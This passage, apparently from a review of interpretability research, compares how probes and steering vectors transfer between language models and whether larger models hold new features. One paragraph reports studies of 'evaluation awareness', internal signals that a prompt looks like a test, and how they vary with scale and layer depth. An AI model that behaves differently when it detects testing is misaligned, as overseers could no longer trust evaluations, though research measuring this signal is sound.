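Simple classification is less demanding than a full description. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved both probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the two mapping rules given above. They tested truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the others, for 12 comparisons in total.

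Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Small losses are hard to see in AUC because it has a maximum of 1. On a scale without this limit, the probes kept 65–79% and still did better than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

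These models differ in family more than in size, so the results are weak evidence about a tenfold increase in size. They do suggest that a transferred direction is easier to read than to steer with. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral text used to train them, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

### Do larger models have new features?

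Mapping a small model's features to a larger model can't reveal features that only the larger model has. Most studies that look for such features instead train a new probe at each size. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 13.4% of 67 datasets for Pythia-14M and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Probes succeeded on at least some datasets for all 25 models, so the signal was present at every size tested.

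*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes for this kind of knowledge beat a random baseline by a steadily wider margin as model size increases from Pythia-70M to 12B. Such increases can be misleading, because larger activation vectors give a probe more dimensions to fit. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), accuracy on relations such as opposites rose in larger models, but so did accuracy on random controls.

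*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports the best candidate for something new in larger models. Probes could read properties of a word's spelling from the word's own tokens in every model, and how well they did so changed little with size. When the prompt contained a question about such a property, a second signal appeared in late layers, at the point where the model was about to answer, and only this signal grew with size. Larger models may therefore be better at retrieving information that small models also have.

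Trends across model sizes can also reverse. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for whether a prompt looks like a test find a stronger signal in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examines 11 models and finds no steady rise with size within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The strongest signal also appeared at an earlier relative depth in larger models, so a researcher who checked only the relative depth that worked in a small model could miss it.

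Few of these studies go above 30 billion parameters. One that does, *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025), compares Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.2-3B. Probes did about equally well on both models for easy distinctions, but did better on the 70B model for hard ones, such as difficult analogies. The 70B model was instruction-tuned, which could account for part of the difference. A more direct way to look for features new to the larger model would be to train several SAEs on it from scratch, keep the features that recur across them, and check which of those no probe on the smaller model can predict.
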